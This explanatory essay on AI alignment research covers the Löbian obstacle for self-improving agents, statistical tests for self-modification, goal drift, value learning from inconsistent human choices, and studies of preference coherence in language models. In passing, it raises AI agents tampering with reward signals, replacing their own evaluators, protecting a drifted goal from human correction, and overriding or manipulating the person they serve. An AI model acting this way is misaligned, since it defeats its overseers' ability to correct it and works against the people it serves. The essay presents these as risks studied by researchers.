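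The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, its utility function and what it knows about its environment. It has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove from these axioms. Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system of this kind leaves some truths unprovable. A worse problem in practice is that nobody knows how to write axioms that could be used to prove much about how a large neural network will behave in the world.

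Even with good axioms, the program would run into trouble if its successor also acted on proofs.

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this trouble in 2013. Call the present version of an agent the parent and the new version the child. Both reason in the same theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The child takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe, where "safe" can stand for anything the parent cares about, such as serving its goal. The parent wants to approve the child without knowing which actions the child will consider. It might reason like this:

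1. If the child takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action the child takes is safe.

The first step follows from the child's design. The parent cannot prove the second step for every action, even though it relies on T for all its own decisions. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if T already proves S. The parent can therefore prove the second step only for actions that it could already prove safe one by one. If T proved the second step for all actions, it would also prove that every action was safe, including the disastrous ones.

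Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the claim that some action is safe, and assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then S". The following argument then works inside T:

1. Suppose that T proves L.
2. Then T proves "if T proves L, then S", because that is equivalent to L.
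3. T also proves that T proves L, because T is strong enough to check its own proofs.
4. From the last two steps, T proves S.
5. By the assumption about trust, S is true.
6. So if T proves L, then S. But this is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
7. Since T proves L, S follows.

The argument never mentions what the action does. The assumption about trust was enough to "prove" it safe.

The parent can avoid this by reasoning in a stronger theory than the child. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a child that uses T. But T₁ can't establish its own reliability either, so approving a child that uses T₁ takes a stronger theory, T₂. An AI that started with T₁₀ could have a chain of ten successors, each with a weaker theory than the one before, and the tenth could not approve another like itself. This problem, called the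 Löbian obstacle, is particularly awkward for recursive self-improvement, in which each version should be able to do more than the last.

The problem also arises outside mathematical proofs. Most logics of knowledge include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form self-referring sentences about its knowledge, Löb's theorem makes every statement provable, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, which many models in game theory and computer science depend on, become inconsistent in this way, and it proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

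### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called agents that approve successors built on the same pattern "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can prove that it is justified in activating the next, without the agents' proof power ever falling below a chosen level. This shows that agents can keep trusting their successors indefinitely. But they considered the result only a partial answer, and their extension to uncertain environments was crude.

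Giving an agent more trust in its successors can cause a different failure. Suppose an agent has to press a button, on any day, and is willing to wait if it can trust its successor to make sure the button gets pressed. Monday's version leaves the button to Tuesday's, Tuesday's leaves it to Wednesday's, and no version ever presses it. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* shows that, in one formal model, naive approaches lead either to this "procrastination paradox" or to the Löbian obstacle.

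Another proposal is to let the child think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that the parent then only has to accept particular conclusions, which is an easier problem. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean making some of its code off limits. The machine could then never improve that code, and the old code would have to keep up with everything the new code produces. The paper also offers a solution for children that do act, based on what an agent is entitled to assert instead of what is true.

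### Trust without certainty

Real agents seldom need certainty, and Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this point and sketches proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility would never strictly prefer to modify themselves. The proofs assume that the environment is fair, meaning that it rewards agents for what they do and not for how they think. Without some such assumption, an environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves.

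The paper's first agent chooses a complete policy in advance, with a response to everything it might observe. It gains nothing by modifying itself, because it could have chosen a policy that does the same things without modifying itself. But this agent has already worked out all its future actions, which the Vingean principle rules out.

An agent that chooses one action at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and someone erases its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. This agent would have a good reason to turn itself into one that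 always chooses green. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never faces problems like this.

In their most realistic theorem, the agent doesn't know what its later self will do, but it must know that its later self will follow the same decision rule and how good the later choice will be. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know which move it is. Each modification can change only one response and can't force further modifications, so the theorem doesn't yet cover recursive self-improvement.

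An unsigned working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces this knowledge with estimates whose average error shrinks toward zero as the agent learns. That is some progress, but an agent with a small average error could still, on rare occasions, rewrite itself disastrously, and it may get no chance to learn from the mistake.

Demski and colleagues hope to do better with logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that an agent hasn't had time to check, so that no easily computed betting strategy can keep making money from the agent's mistakes. This suits an agent that can't carry out its successor's calculations. But the early probabilities can be almost anything, and Demski and colleagues' decision rule relies on them.

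In *seeking collaborators*, Demski mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction. He has lost interest in the proof-based approach, and he knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still working on tiling. He thinks the results need a lot more work before they can offer much practical advice, which seems right.

### When the successor sees the world differently

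Even an agent that could read its successor's goal might be unable to tell whether it was the same as its own. A more capable successor will probably have a different model of the world, which can leave the old goal without a clear meaning, as with the AI built to remove phlogiston. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the model the agent uses to describe its environment.

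He tried out a solution on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. de Blanc's program searched for the translation that made each model as good as possible at predicting what happens in the other. It matched the cells like this:

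| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent's goal survives the translation unchanged because the longer corridor still has a right end, but other goals would not. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old cell 3, its target would have been both the third cell from the left and the second from the right. In the longer corridor, those are different cells. De Blanc's translation would give the new cell 4 a value of 1 and the new cell 3 a value of about 0.5, so the agent would go to cell 4. But the old goal gives no reason to prefer "second from the right" to "third from the left", because the agent never had to distinguish them.

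de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models. An agent could avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its model changes. But people usually want an AI to change the world, not its inputs, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with the signal.

Even a perfect proof could give a self-improving AI only limited assurance that its successor shares its goal. The AI can check the successor's goal only in terms of concepts it already has, and two goals that agree in every situation it can describe may call for different actions once the successor learns more.

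### Failures too rare or too distant to matter

Computing power also limits how carefully an agent can compare its possible successors. Tětek and colleagues showed that an agent that accepts any choice within 0.01 points of the best may approve a successor that abandons its goal after 66 steps, because the loss is so far away. The agent may also approve a successor that has a small chance of failing much sooner. In the earlier example, the agent's whole future was worth at most 10 points. Suppose a successor will abandon the goal for good if it makes a particular first observation, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. This lowers the agent's expected score by less than 0.01, so the agent may accept the successor. If that observation occurs, the agent loses almost all of that value.

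Small errors in an agent's beliefs, like small errors in its utility function, don't compound over many rewrites. If an agent always makes the best choice by its own beliefs, but its probabilities are off by up to one percentage point at each step, it can lose at most about 1.7 of its 10 points.

An agent that knew it chose imperfectly might be more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open and point out that the agent's reasoning about its own errors would contain errors too.

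### Testing instead of proving

Today's self-modifying systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rely on tests instead of proofs. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a test can guarantee. The system it describes freezes a proposed new version, compares it with the current one on fresh examples, and adopts it only if there is strong enough evidence that it scores better.

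Over many revisions, a fixed standard of evidence is too lax. If 100 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit δ on the total risk and allow the kth test an error probability of

δ/[k(k + 1)].

With δ at 5%, the first test may be wrong 2.5% of the time, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, even if the tests go on forever.

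The drawback is that later tests need more evidence. Suppose a new version really is two percentage points better, and the developers want a 90% chance of accepting it. By one of Wu and colleagues' formulas, about 59,000 examples are enough for the first test, but the hundredth needs about 126,000. They also simulated a system that skipped this work. It went through 40 rounds of proposed changes and adopted whatever looked better on eight examples. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement.

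The guarantee covers only the score that the developers chose. A successor with a different goal would pass if it scored better, so preserving a goal this way requires a test that measures the goal in the situations the successor will face. The system must also be unable to rewrite the test. Wu and colleagues keep the evaluator and its records outside the part that can change, and require a separate justification for changing either. A self-improving AI that wanted to replace its evaluator would again face a version of the parent's problem.

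A good score for one successor is also weak evidence about the next. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on systems that revise their own improvement methods and found that evaluations focus more on capability gains than on whether the systems still obey their constraints.

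### How small risks add up

Any of these methods will leave some chance of error. If each revision independently has a probability p of changing the final goal, and nothing changes it back, the chance that the goal survives n revisions is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Chance of a change per revision | Survives 100 revisions | Survives 1,000 | Survives 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0% |
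| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For a goal to have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 revisions, the risk of losing it in each revision has to be about 1 in 100,000. Testing alone could hardly establish that, because developers would need to see about 300,000 independent revisions without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was that low.

Nobody has measured p for a self-modifying AI, and it probably wouldn't stay constant. A more capable version might be better at checking its successor. If the risk per revision fell quickly enough, as it does in Wu and colleagues' scheme, the total risk could stay small through any number of revisions. The risks also might not be independent, since one flaw in the checking method could affect every revision that relies on it.

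Human correction would make an agent's original goal much more likely to survive repeated revisions. If each revision had a 0.1% risk of changing the goal, and people caught and reversed 99 out of every 100 changes, the risk would fall to 0.001% per revision, and the chance of the goal surviving 1,000 revisions would rise from 37% to 99%. But people would have to catch each change early, because a version whose goal has changed has as much reason to protect its new goal as the previous version had to protect the old one.

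## What an AI can learn from people whose goals conflict

Even an AI that kept its goal through every rewrite would need someone to give it a good one. Few researchers expect to write down everything people care about, so many want AIs to infer what people want from their behaviour or statements and act on it. This is called value learning, and it is harder when a person's choices conflict, as they often do.

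### Inferring wants from choices

The best-known method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply the reward function, which scores each action in each situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the inverse problem as inferring that function from an expert's behaviour. An AI that only copied the behaviour would do no better than the person and might fail in a new situation. If it instead infers that Ruth takes a certain bus to get to work quickly, it can suggest a faster one.

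Since people make slips, researchers usually assume that they are "noisily rational":

P(option) ∝ e^(β × utility),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Ruth drinks tea on 73% of mornings and coffee on the rest. The formula fits if tea is worth 1 more to her than coffee and β is 1. It fits equally well if tea is worth 10 more and β is 0.1, because, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, behaviour depends only on the two multiplied together. Her choices can't distinguish a strong preference that she acts on carelessly from a weak one that she acts on carefully.

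A person's slips can help an observer judge how strong her preferences are. If Ruth drank tea every morning, an AI would learn that she preferred it but not by how much.

Systematic inconsistency is a bigger problem. Suppose Ruth picks soup over burgers 90% of the time, burgers over fish 90% of the time, and fish over soup 90% of the time. The formula's best fit gives all three dinners the same utility, so an AI that relied on it would conclude that she didn't care which she ate, even though her choices are very regular. The problem is different for someone who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. The formula fits his behaviour well by giving cigarettes a high utility, so an AI that used it to help him might buy him more cigarettes.

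People also get better at choosing with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an AI that watches someone who starts out choosing badly and improves. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring what the person wants, and show that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

### One cake-eater, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward combined with a planner. The reward stands for what she wants. The planner turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. An AI sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. For any reward, some planner would produce the behaviour the AI saw.

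Suppose Ruth eats a slice of cake every afternoon. Here are three explanations:

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | Always picks what she wants most | Buy her cake |
| Perfectly irrational cake-hater | To avoid cake | Always picks what she wants least | Keep cake away from her |
| Creature of habit | Nothing | Acts by habit, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |

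Watching Ruth for longer won't help, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows everything she would ever do. Asking her won't help either, because her answers are also behaviour. She may say that she loves cake, but the perfectly irrational cake-hater would say so too.

A wrong guess could lead to a very large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to conclude that if an AI knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

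Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If an explanation fits Ruth's behaviour, running its planner on its reward generates that behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of what she does. A few lines of code are enough to turn that description into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. For the cake-lover, the extra code gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else.

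A more believable account, in which Ruth likes cake, worries about her health and sometimes gives in to temptation, must also specify how strong the temptation is and when she resists it. Real biases involve many such details. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

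This part of the argument is a conjecture, since nobody has written out a full account of a person and measured its length. What counts as simple also depends on the programming language. But a preference for simplicity would fail even if the believable account were short. An account that reverses everything Ruth wants, and also has her planner pursue the opposite of those wants, produces the same behaviour and makes the program almost no longer. An AI that picked the reversed account would work against everything she actually wants.

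People can judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions they didn't learn just by watching behaviour. One such assumption might be that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want. If an AI could start from the same assumptions, it could perhaps learn the rest from data.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes assuming that people make good use of limited time and brainpower. This assumption makes the cake-hater very unlikely, because finding the worst option every time takes as much thought as finding the best. It also gives more weight to decisions people think about for longer. If Ruth takes cake whenever she passes the counter, but leaves it out when she sits down to plan her meals, the plan is better evidence of what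 she wants.

Shared assumptions can rule out the idea that Ruth hates cake more easily than they can show whether she eats it out of love, habit or temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Two observers with different ideas about self-control might both find Ruth easy to understand and still disagree about whether to buy her cake.

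Evidence about how a person makes a choice might show which goal she is pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. She calls either way, but she reasons from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. To tell these apart in a human, an observer would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob. An early example of this kind of evidence is the experiment in which magnetic pulses made people choose immediate rewards more often without changing how they rated them.

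### Building the biases in

Another option is to give the AI a list of likely biases and let it infer which ones a person has. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried this with a simulated person walking through a small grid of streets to get lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. Each place had an immediate and a delayed payoff, so donuts could be tempting up close but worse overall.

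The walker might discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, with or without realising it. A "naive" walker takes the shortest route to the café, passes a donut store and goes in. A "sophisticated" walker knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

Evans and colleagues' program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and carelessness, and calculates how well each explains the route. Suppose a naive walker sets off for the café but ends up at the donut store on the way. She must value the café more than donuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts.

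In one test, the walker ate donuts on two trips and reached the café by the long route on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts, and could explain the long route only as a mistake.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café, but the 7-point margin of error includes an even split, so this is weak support. Stronger support came from 120 people who had already seen her go to the café twice. They rated temptation, or an effort to avoid it, as the best explanation of her next route. Participants without that background more often suggested that she preferred one donut store to the other or had a false belief, such as thinking that the noodle shop was open.

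If Ruth sometimes walked home the long way to avoid the bakery, an AI using this method might discover that she would rather eat less cake. It would never conclude that she hated cake and always chose the worst option, because the program's list of possible people includes no one like that. The method therefore relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary. If Ruth had a bias that wasn't on the list, the program would probably mistake it for a taste. Evans and colleagues call their work a first step and say that it needs more realistic settings and a better standard than human guesses.

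Their program also treats whatever has the highest payoff before discounting as what the walker really prefers. That favours the Ruth who plans her meals over the Ruth at the cake counter, much as Thaler and Shefrin's model favours the planner over the doers. Many people would agree with this if Ruth were forty, but it seems less obvious if she is ninety and has less time to benefit from eating carefully.

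A bias that the AI knows about can even make a person easier to understand. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie nearby, so her route doesn't reveal which reward is larger for her. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But an AI that didn't know she was an optimist could draw the wrong conclusion from her route.

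### Weighing one drive against another

Even if an AI correctly inferred that Ruth had two conflicting drives, it would still have to decide how to serve both. One approach borrows a theorem about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that each member of a group satisfies the axioms of expected utility, that they all have the same beliefs, and that an AI acting for them also satisfies the axioms. If the AI prefers one option to another whenever every member does, it must maximise a weighted sum,

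U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

with fixed weights.

Treat Ruth's wish for pleasure and her wish for health as the two members. The table scores three plans on each drive and shows the totals for different weights on pleasure, with the rest of the weight on health:

| Plan | Pleasure | Health | Total with weight 0.2 | With 0.5 | With 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake every day | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
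| Cake at weekends | 6 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| No cake | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The best plan depends on the weight given to pleasure. Eating cake every day is best if that weight is above about 0.64, and eating no cake is best if it is below about 0.33.

The AI can't work out from Ruth's behaviour which weight to use. If she is perfectly rational and eats cake every day, the weight on pleasure could be anything from 0.64 to 1, though seeing her make other choices would narrow that range. If she is giving in to temptation, the weight could be 0.2.

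The result of using equal weights depends on how the AI scales the scores. Multiplying all the health scores by three represents the health drive just as well, but eating no cake then beats eating cake at weekends by 15 to 13.5. Harsanyi defended equal weights for people by imagining someone who might turn out to be any member of the group. That argument is hard to apply to Ruth's drives, because she won't turn out to be one of them.

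Bargaining avoids the problem of scale. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what they would get without an agreement. If Ruth's drives would both get 0 without an agreement, cake at weekends has a product of 6 × 7 = 42 and the other plans have a product of 0. Tripling the health scores triples every product, so cake at weekends still has the largest.

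But the result now depends on what happens if the drives don't agree. If Ruth carries on eating cake every day, her wish for pleasure already gets 10 and has nothing to gain from any other plan, so nothing changes. If she starts from a strict diet instead, her wish for health can block any cake. The AI no longer has to choose weights, but it has to choose a starting point, and her behaviour may not settle that either.

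Bargaining can go disastrously wrong if the outcome that applies without an agreement is badly chosen. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reports Thomas Cederborg's objection to a scheme in which one randomly chosen party gets its way if there is no agreement. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. Without an agreement, the expected value for the rest is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do better to hand over everything and get 0. If a person's drives bargained this way, a self-destructive drive could exploit the others.

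A wrong weight or starting point would also be hard to correct later if the AI protected it as part of its final goal.

### What she would want on reflection

The AI could also try to work out how Ruth would resolve the conflict herself. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) argues formally that agents facing a conflict get better results when they reconsider their options and values before making a trade-off. Ruth might realise that what she looks forward to each afternoon is twenty minutes away from her desk, and that a walk would do just as well. The paper assumes that reflection takes almost no time or effort.

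In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested giving a superintelligent AI a goal of this kind for the whole of humanity. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks there is a diamond in it. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend gives him B. Yudkowsky extends this to what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where these wishes largely agreed.

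If Ruth wishes that she didn't crave sugar, and would still wish it after learning all the relevant facts, this probably counts against giving her the cake. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be much more cautious about promoting something than about preventing a choice people would regret. It also has to allow for what he calls spread, where a person's reflection could go several ways, and muddle, where a person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. If there is too much of either, the AI should leave the question open and ask its programmers, or shut down.

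A serious objection is that the answer may depend on the order in which Ruth reflects. Suppose she thinks about her health first and decides to get rid of her craving for cake. When she later thinks about pleasure, cake no longer gives her much, so she sees no reason to reconsider. If she thinks about pleasure first, she may decide she has been too hard on herself and stop feeling guilty. When she later reads about the health risks of sugar, she accepts them. Both versions of Ruth know the same facts and are content with their decision.

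Some evidence suggests that people work like this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. Yudkowsky himself expects that different possible future versions of Fred, each with years of further education, would probably design different AIs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that a person's idealised values can't serve as a privileged standard without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out.

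Yudkowsky would reply that the AI should act only where the different versions agree. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could predict what she would ask for after learning that her preferences were circular. If her request depended on how someone explained the circularity to her, the AI could let her choose from all three toppings at once, or just make sure that the pizza wasn't poisonous. Similarly, every version of Ruth would want to know if the cake had gone off, and the AI could leave the rest to her.

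This is a sensible way to treat Ruth, but the AI learns less from her the more her possible selves disagree. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for AI to discover. *Position* (2026) would therefore start with requirements such as accuracy, honesty and competence, which help with almost any goal and don't depend on working out what people would ultimately want. These requirements would stop an AI from lying to Ruth about sugar but wouldn't tell it whether to buy the cake.

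An AI that talks to Ruth while she reflects can also influence the conclusions she reaches. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system judged only by whether it satisfies people's stated preferences could succeed by changing those preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI serving an irrational person can have a reason to override her choices, because her own decisions get her less of what she wants than the AI's would.

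### Leaving the conflict in the model

An AI could instead accept that Ruth has no settled ranking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that the usual way of collecting data hides when people lack one. Developers often train language models by making people pick one of two answers, without letting them say that they can't compare the two.

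Benavoli and colleagues model someone who has two utility functions and, when she has to choose, combines them with a weight that varies each time. Suppose Ruth cares about pleasure and health, and her weight on pleasure varies around 0.5. If she has to choose between cake every day and no cake, she will pick cake about half the time. But she will always choose a fresh slice over a stale one that is no healthier. An AI that assumes she has one utility function will treat her changing answers as mistakes, even though she never picks an option that is worse for both pleasure and health.

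This could affect whether the AI lets her make decisions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, in their model, an AI that is certain of a person's utility function and thinks she makes mistakes always calculates that it will do better by not deferring to her. If a rational person can say that two options are incomparable, and the AI keeps track of both utility functions, deferring to her is never a dominated choice. When the person also makes real mistakes, the result depends on the case.

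Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish two kinds of indecision. Someone choosing between two options may have strong reasons on both sides, or hardly any reason on either. In their simulations, letting people report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions a program needed to learn their preferences, even when the program couldn't tell which kind of indecision it was.

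Flanigan and Si also describe preferences that no single comparison can reveal. Their examples are preferences about rules for making many decisions, such as the preference that a rule not harm one group more than others. Ruth might have a similar preference about cake. If she wants it no more than twice a week, whether she wants it today depends on what she eats on the other days. An AI that asked her "cake or fruit?" each afternoon and ignored the rest of the week would see her change her mind for no apparent reason. Flanigan and Si prove that some such preferences can't be detected from separate comparisons, even if the AI knows that they might exist.

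Preferential gaps are hard to learn from choices alone. No weighted sum can represent them. Wang (2025) notes in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that listing the options that no other option beats on every objective doesn't identify them either. Such a list can include options the person considers equal, or even options between which she has a clear preference. An AI would do better to offer Ruth a slightly improved cake and ask again, as in the small-improvement argument.

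This approach makes fewer unjustified claims about Ruth than a single utility function would, but it leaves two problems. First, saying "I can't decide" is also behaviour, and the perfectly irrational cake-hater could say it too, so the AI still needs assumptions about how Ruth's answers relate to what she wants. Second, if Ruth asks the AI to order her groceries while she is away, it has to choose whether to include cake even though she hasn't decided.

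### Following a role instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that inferring a reward function can work for a narrow task, such as planning a trip, in which people are willing to trade one value off against another. But they think an assistant that helps someone over many years should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, and treat the person's preferences as one thing it needs to learn about.

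According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person wants. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them, and it may refuse to help her harm others. They argue that developers already do something like this. The people who compare a language model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which may have little to do with what they want for themselves.

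In the cake case, this gives the assistant much less need to choose between the three explanations. If Ruth asks for cake, the assistant can order it without deciding whether she truly loves it. If she asked last month for help with eating less sugar, the assistant can remind her of that and then do as she says. It still has to assume that her words mean roughly what they would for most people, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem still applies. But it needs to know much less about her than an AI trying to maximise her utility.

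The standards can conflict too. Suppose Ruth told the assistant last month never to order cake, even if she begged, and today she is begging. Respecting her choices could mean following either instruction. Someone has to decide which takes priority, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on such standards. That would at least make the decision public, whereas Ruth couldn't see a decision encoded as a weight in a learned reward function.

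It is also unclear whether an AI would keep such standards as it rewrote itself. Many of them are rules about the AI's own conduct, such as not manipulating the person it serves. Steven Byrnes expects rules of this kind to be the easiest to lose. The AI's developers would need the rules to also cover the systems it builds.

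## Do more capable models have more coherent goals?

An AI can keep its goals while rewriting itself only if it has goals to begin with. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models have coherent preferences, and whether more capable models have more coherent ones, as the case for convergence would suggest. The tested models weren't modifying themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about an AI that could. The results also conflict, largely because the studies measure different kinds of coherence.

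### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from a set of about 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour one letter.

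They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

The function Φ turns the gap between two outcomes' average utilities into a probability, which is 50% when there is no gap and close to 100% when the gap is large. Suppose a model picks a kayak over a horse 84% of the time, and a horse over $10 equally often. These choices fit if the kayak has an average utility of 2, the horse 1 and the $10 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the model picks the kayak over the $10 98% of the time. If the model usually picks the $10 instead, its preferences form a cycle and no set of utilities can fit all three choices.

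Utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. On this evidence, coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense increases with scale.

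The preferences were also fairly stable. The way GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked outcomes changed little across seven languages and different wordings. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

One finding fits less well with the idea of a lasting utility function. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum in one to sixty months. A hyperbolic curve described GPT-4o's choices closely, and such curves fitted better as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues take this to mean that larger models put considerable weight on the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting also leads people to plan to wait for a larger reward and then take a smaller, earlier one. If models acted on these curves, the more capable ones could be more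 consistent at any one moment and still go back on their plans. However, the models never actually had to wait, so they might just be giving the answers people tend to give.

Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose between two outcomes, with no option to say that they couldn't compare them. They treat more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but a model with a preferential gap, which can't compare the two outcomes, would also have to pick one. Their results therefore don't show whether larger models have fewer gaps or just choose more decisively when they have one.

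### When the model has to do what it chose

Stating a preference doesn't commit you to acting on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they had picked. In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between questions to answer, such as requests to explain a concept or give relationship advice.

More capable models again had fewer cycles. The correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its rate of cycles was −0.67. But some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues left out the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the correlation between the models' ranks was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment with tasks from nine industries, the correlation after the same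 kind of exclusion was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

Whether to exclude those models depends on what a position bias means. Mazeika and colleagues think a model that always answers "A" to a question is expressing indifference, and they find that averaging over both orders of the options makes its other choices easier to predict. Wang and colleagues think cycles are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent values. Both could be right about different cases. Always taking the first option is a harmless way to break a tie, but not when the model's other choices imply a clear preference.

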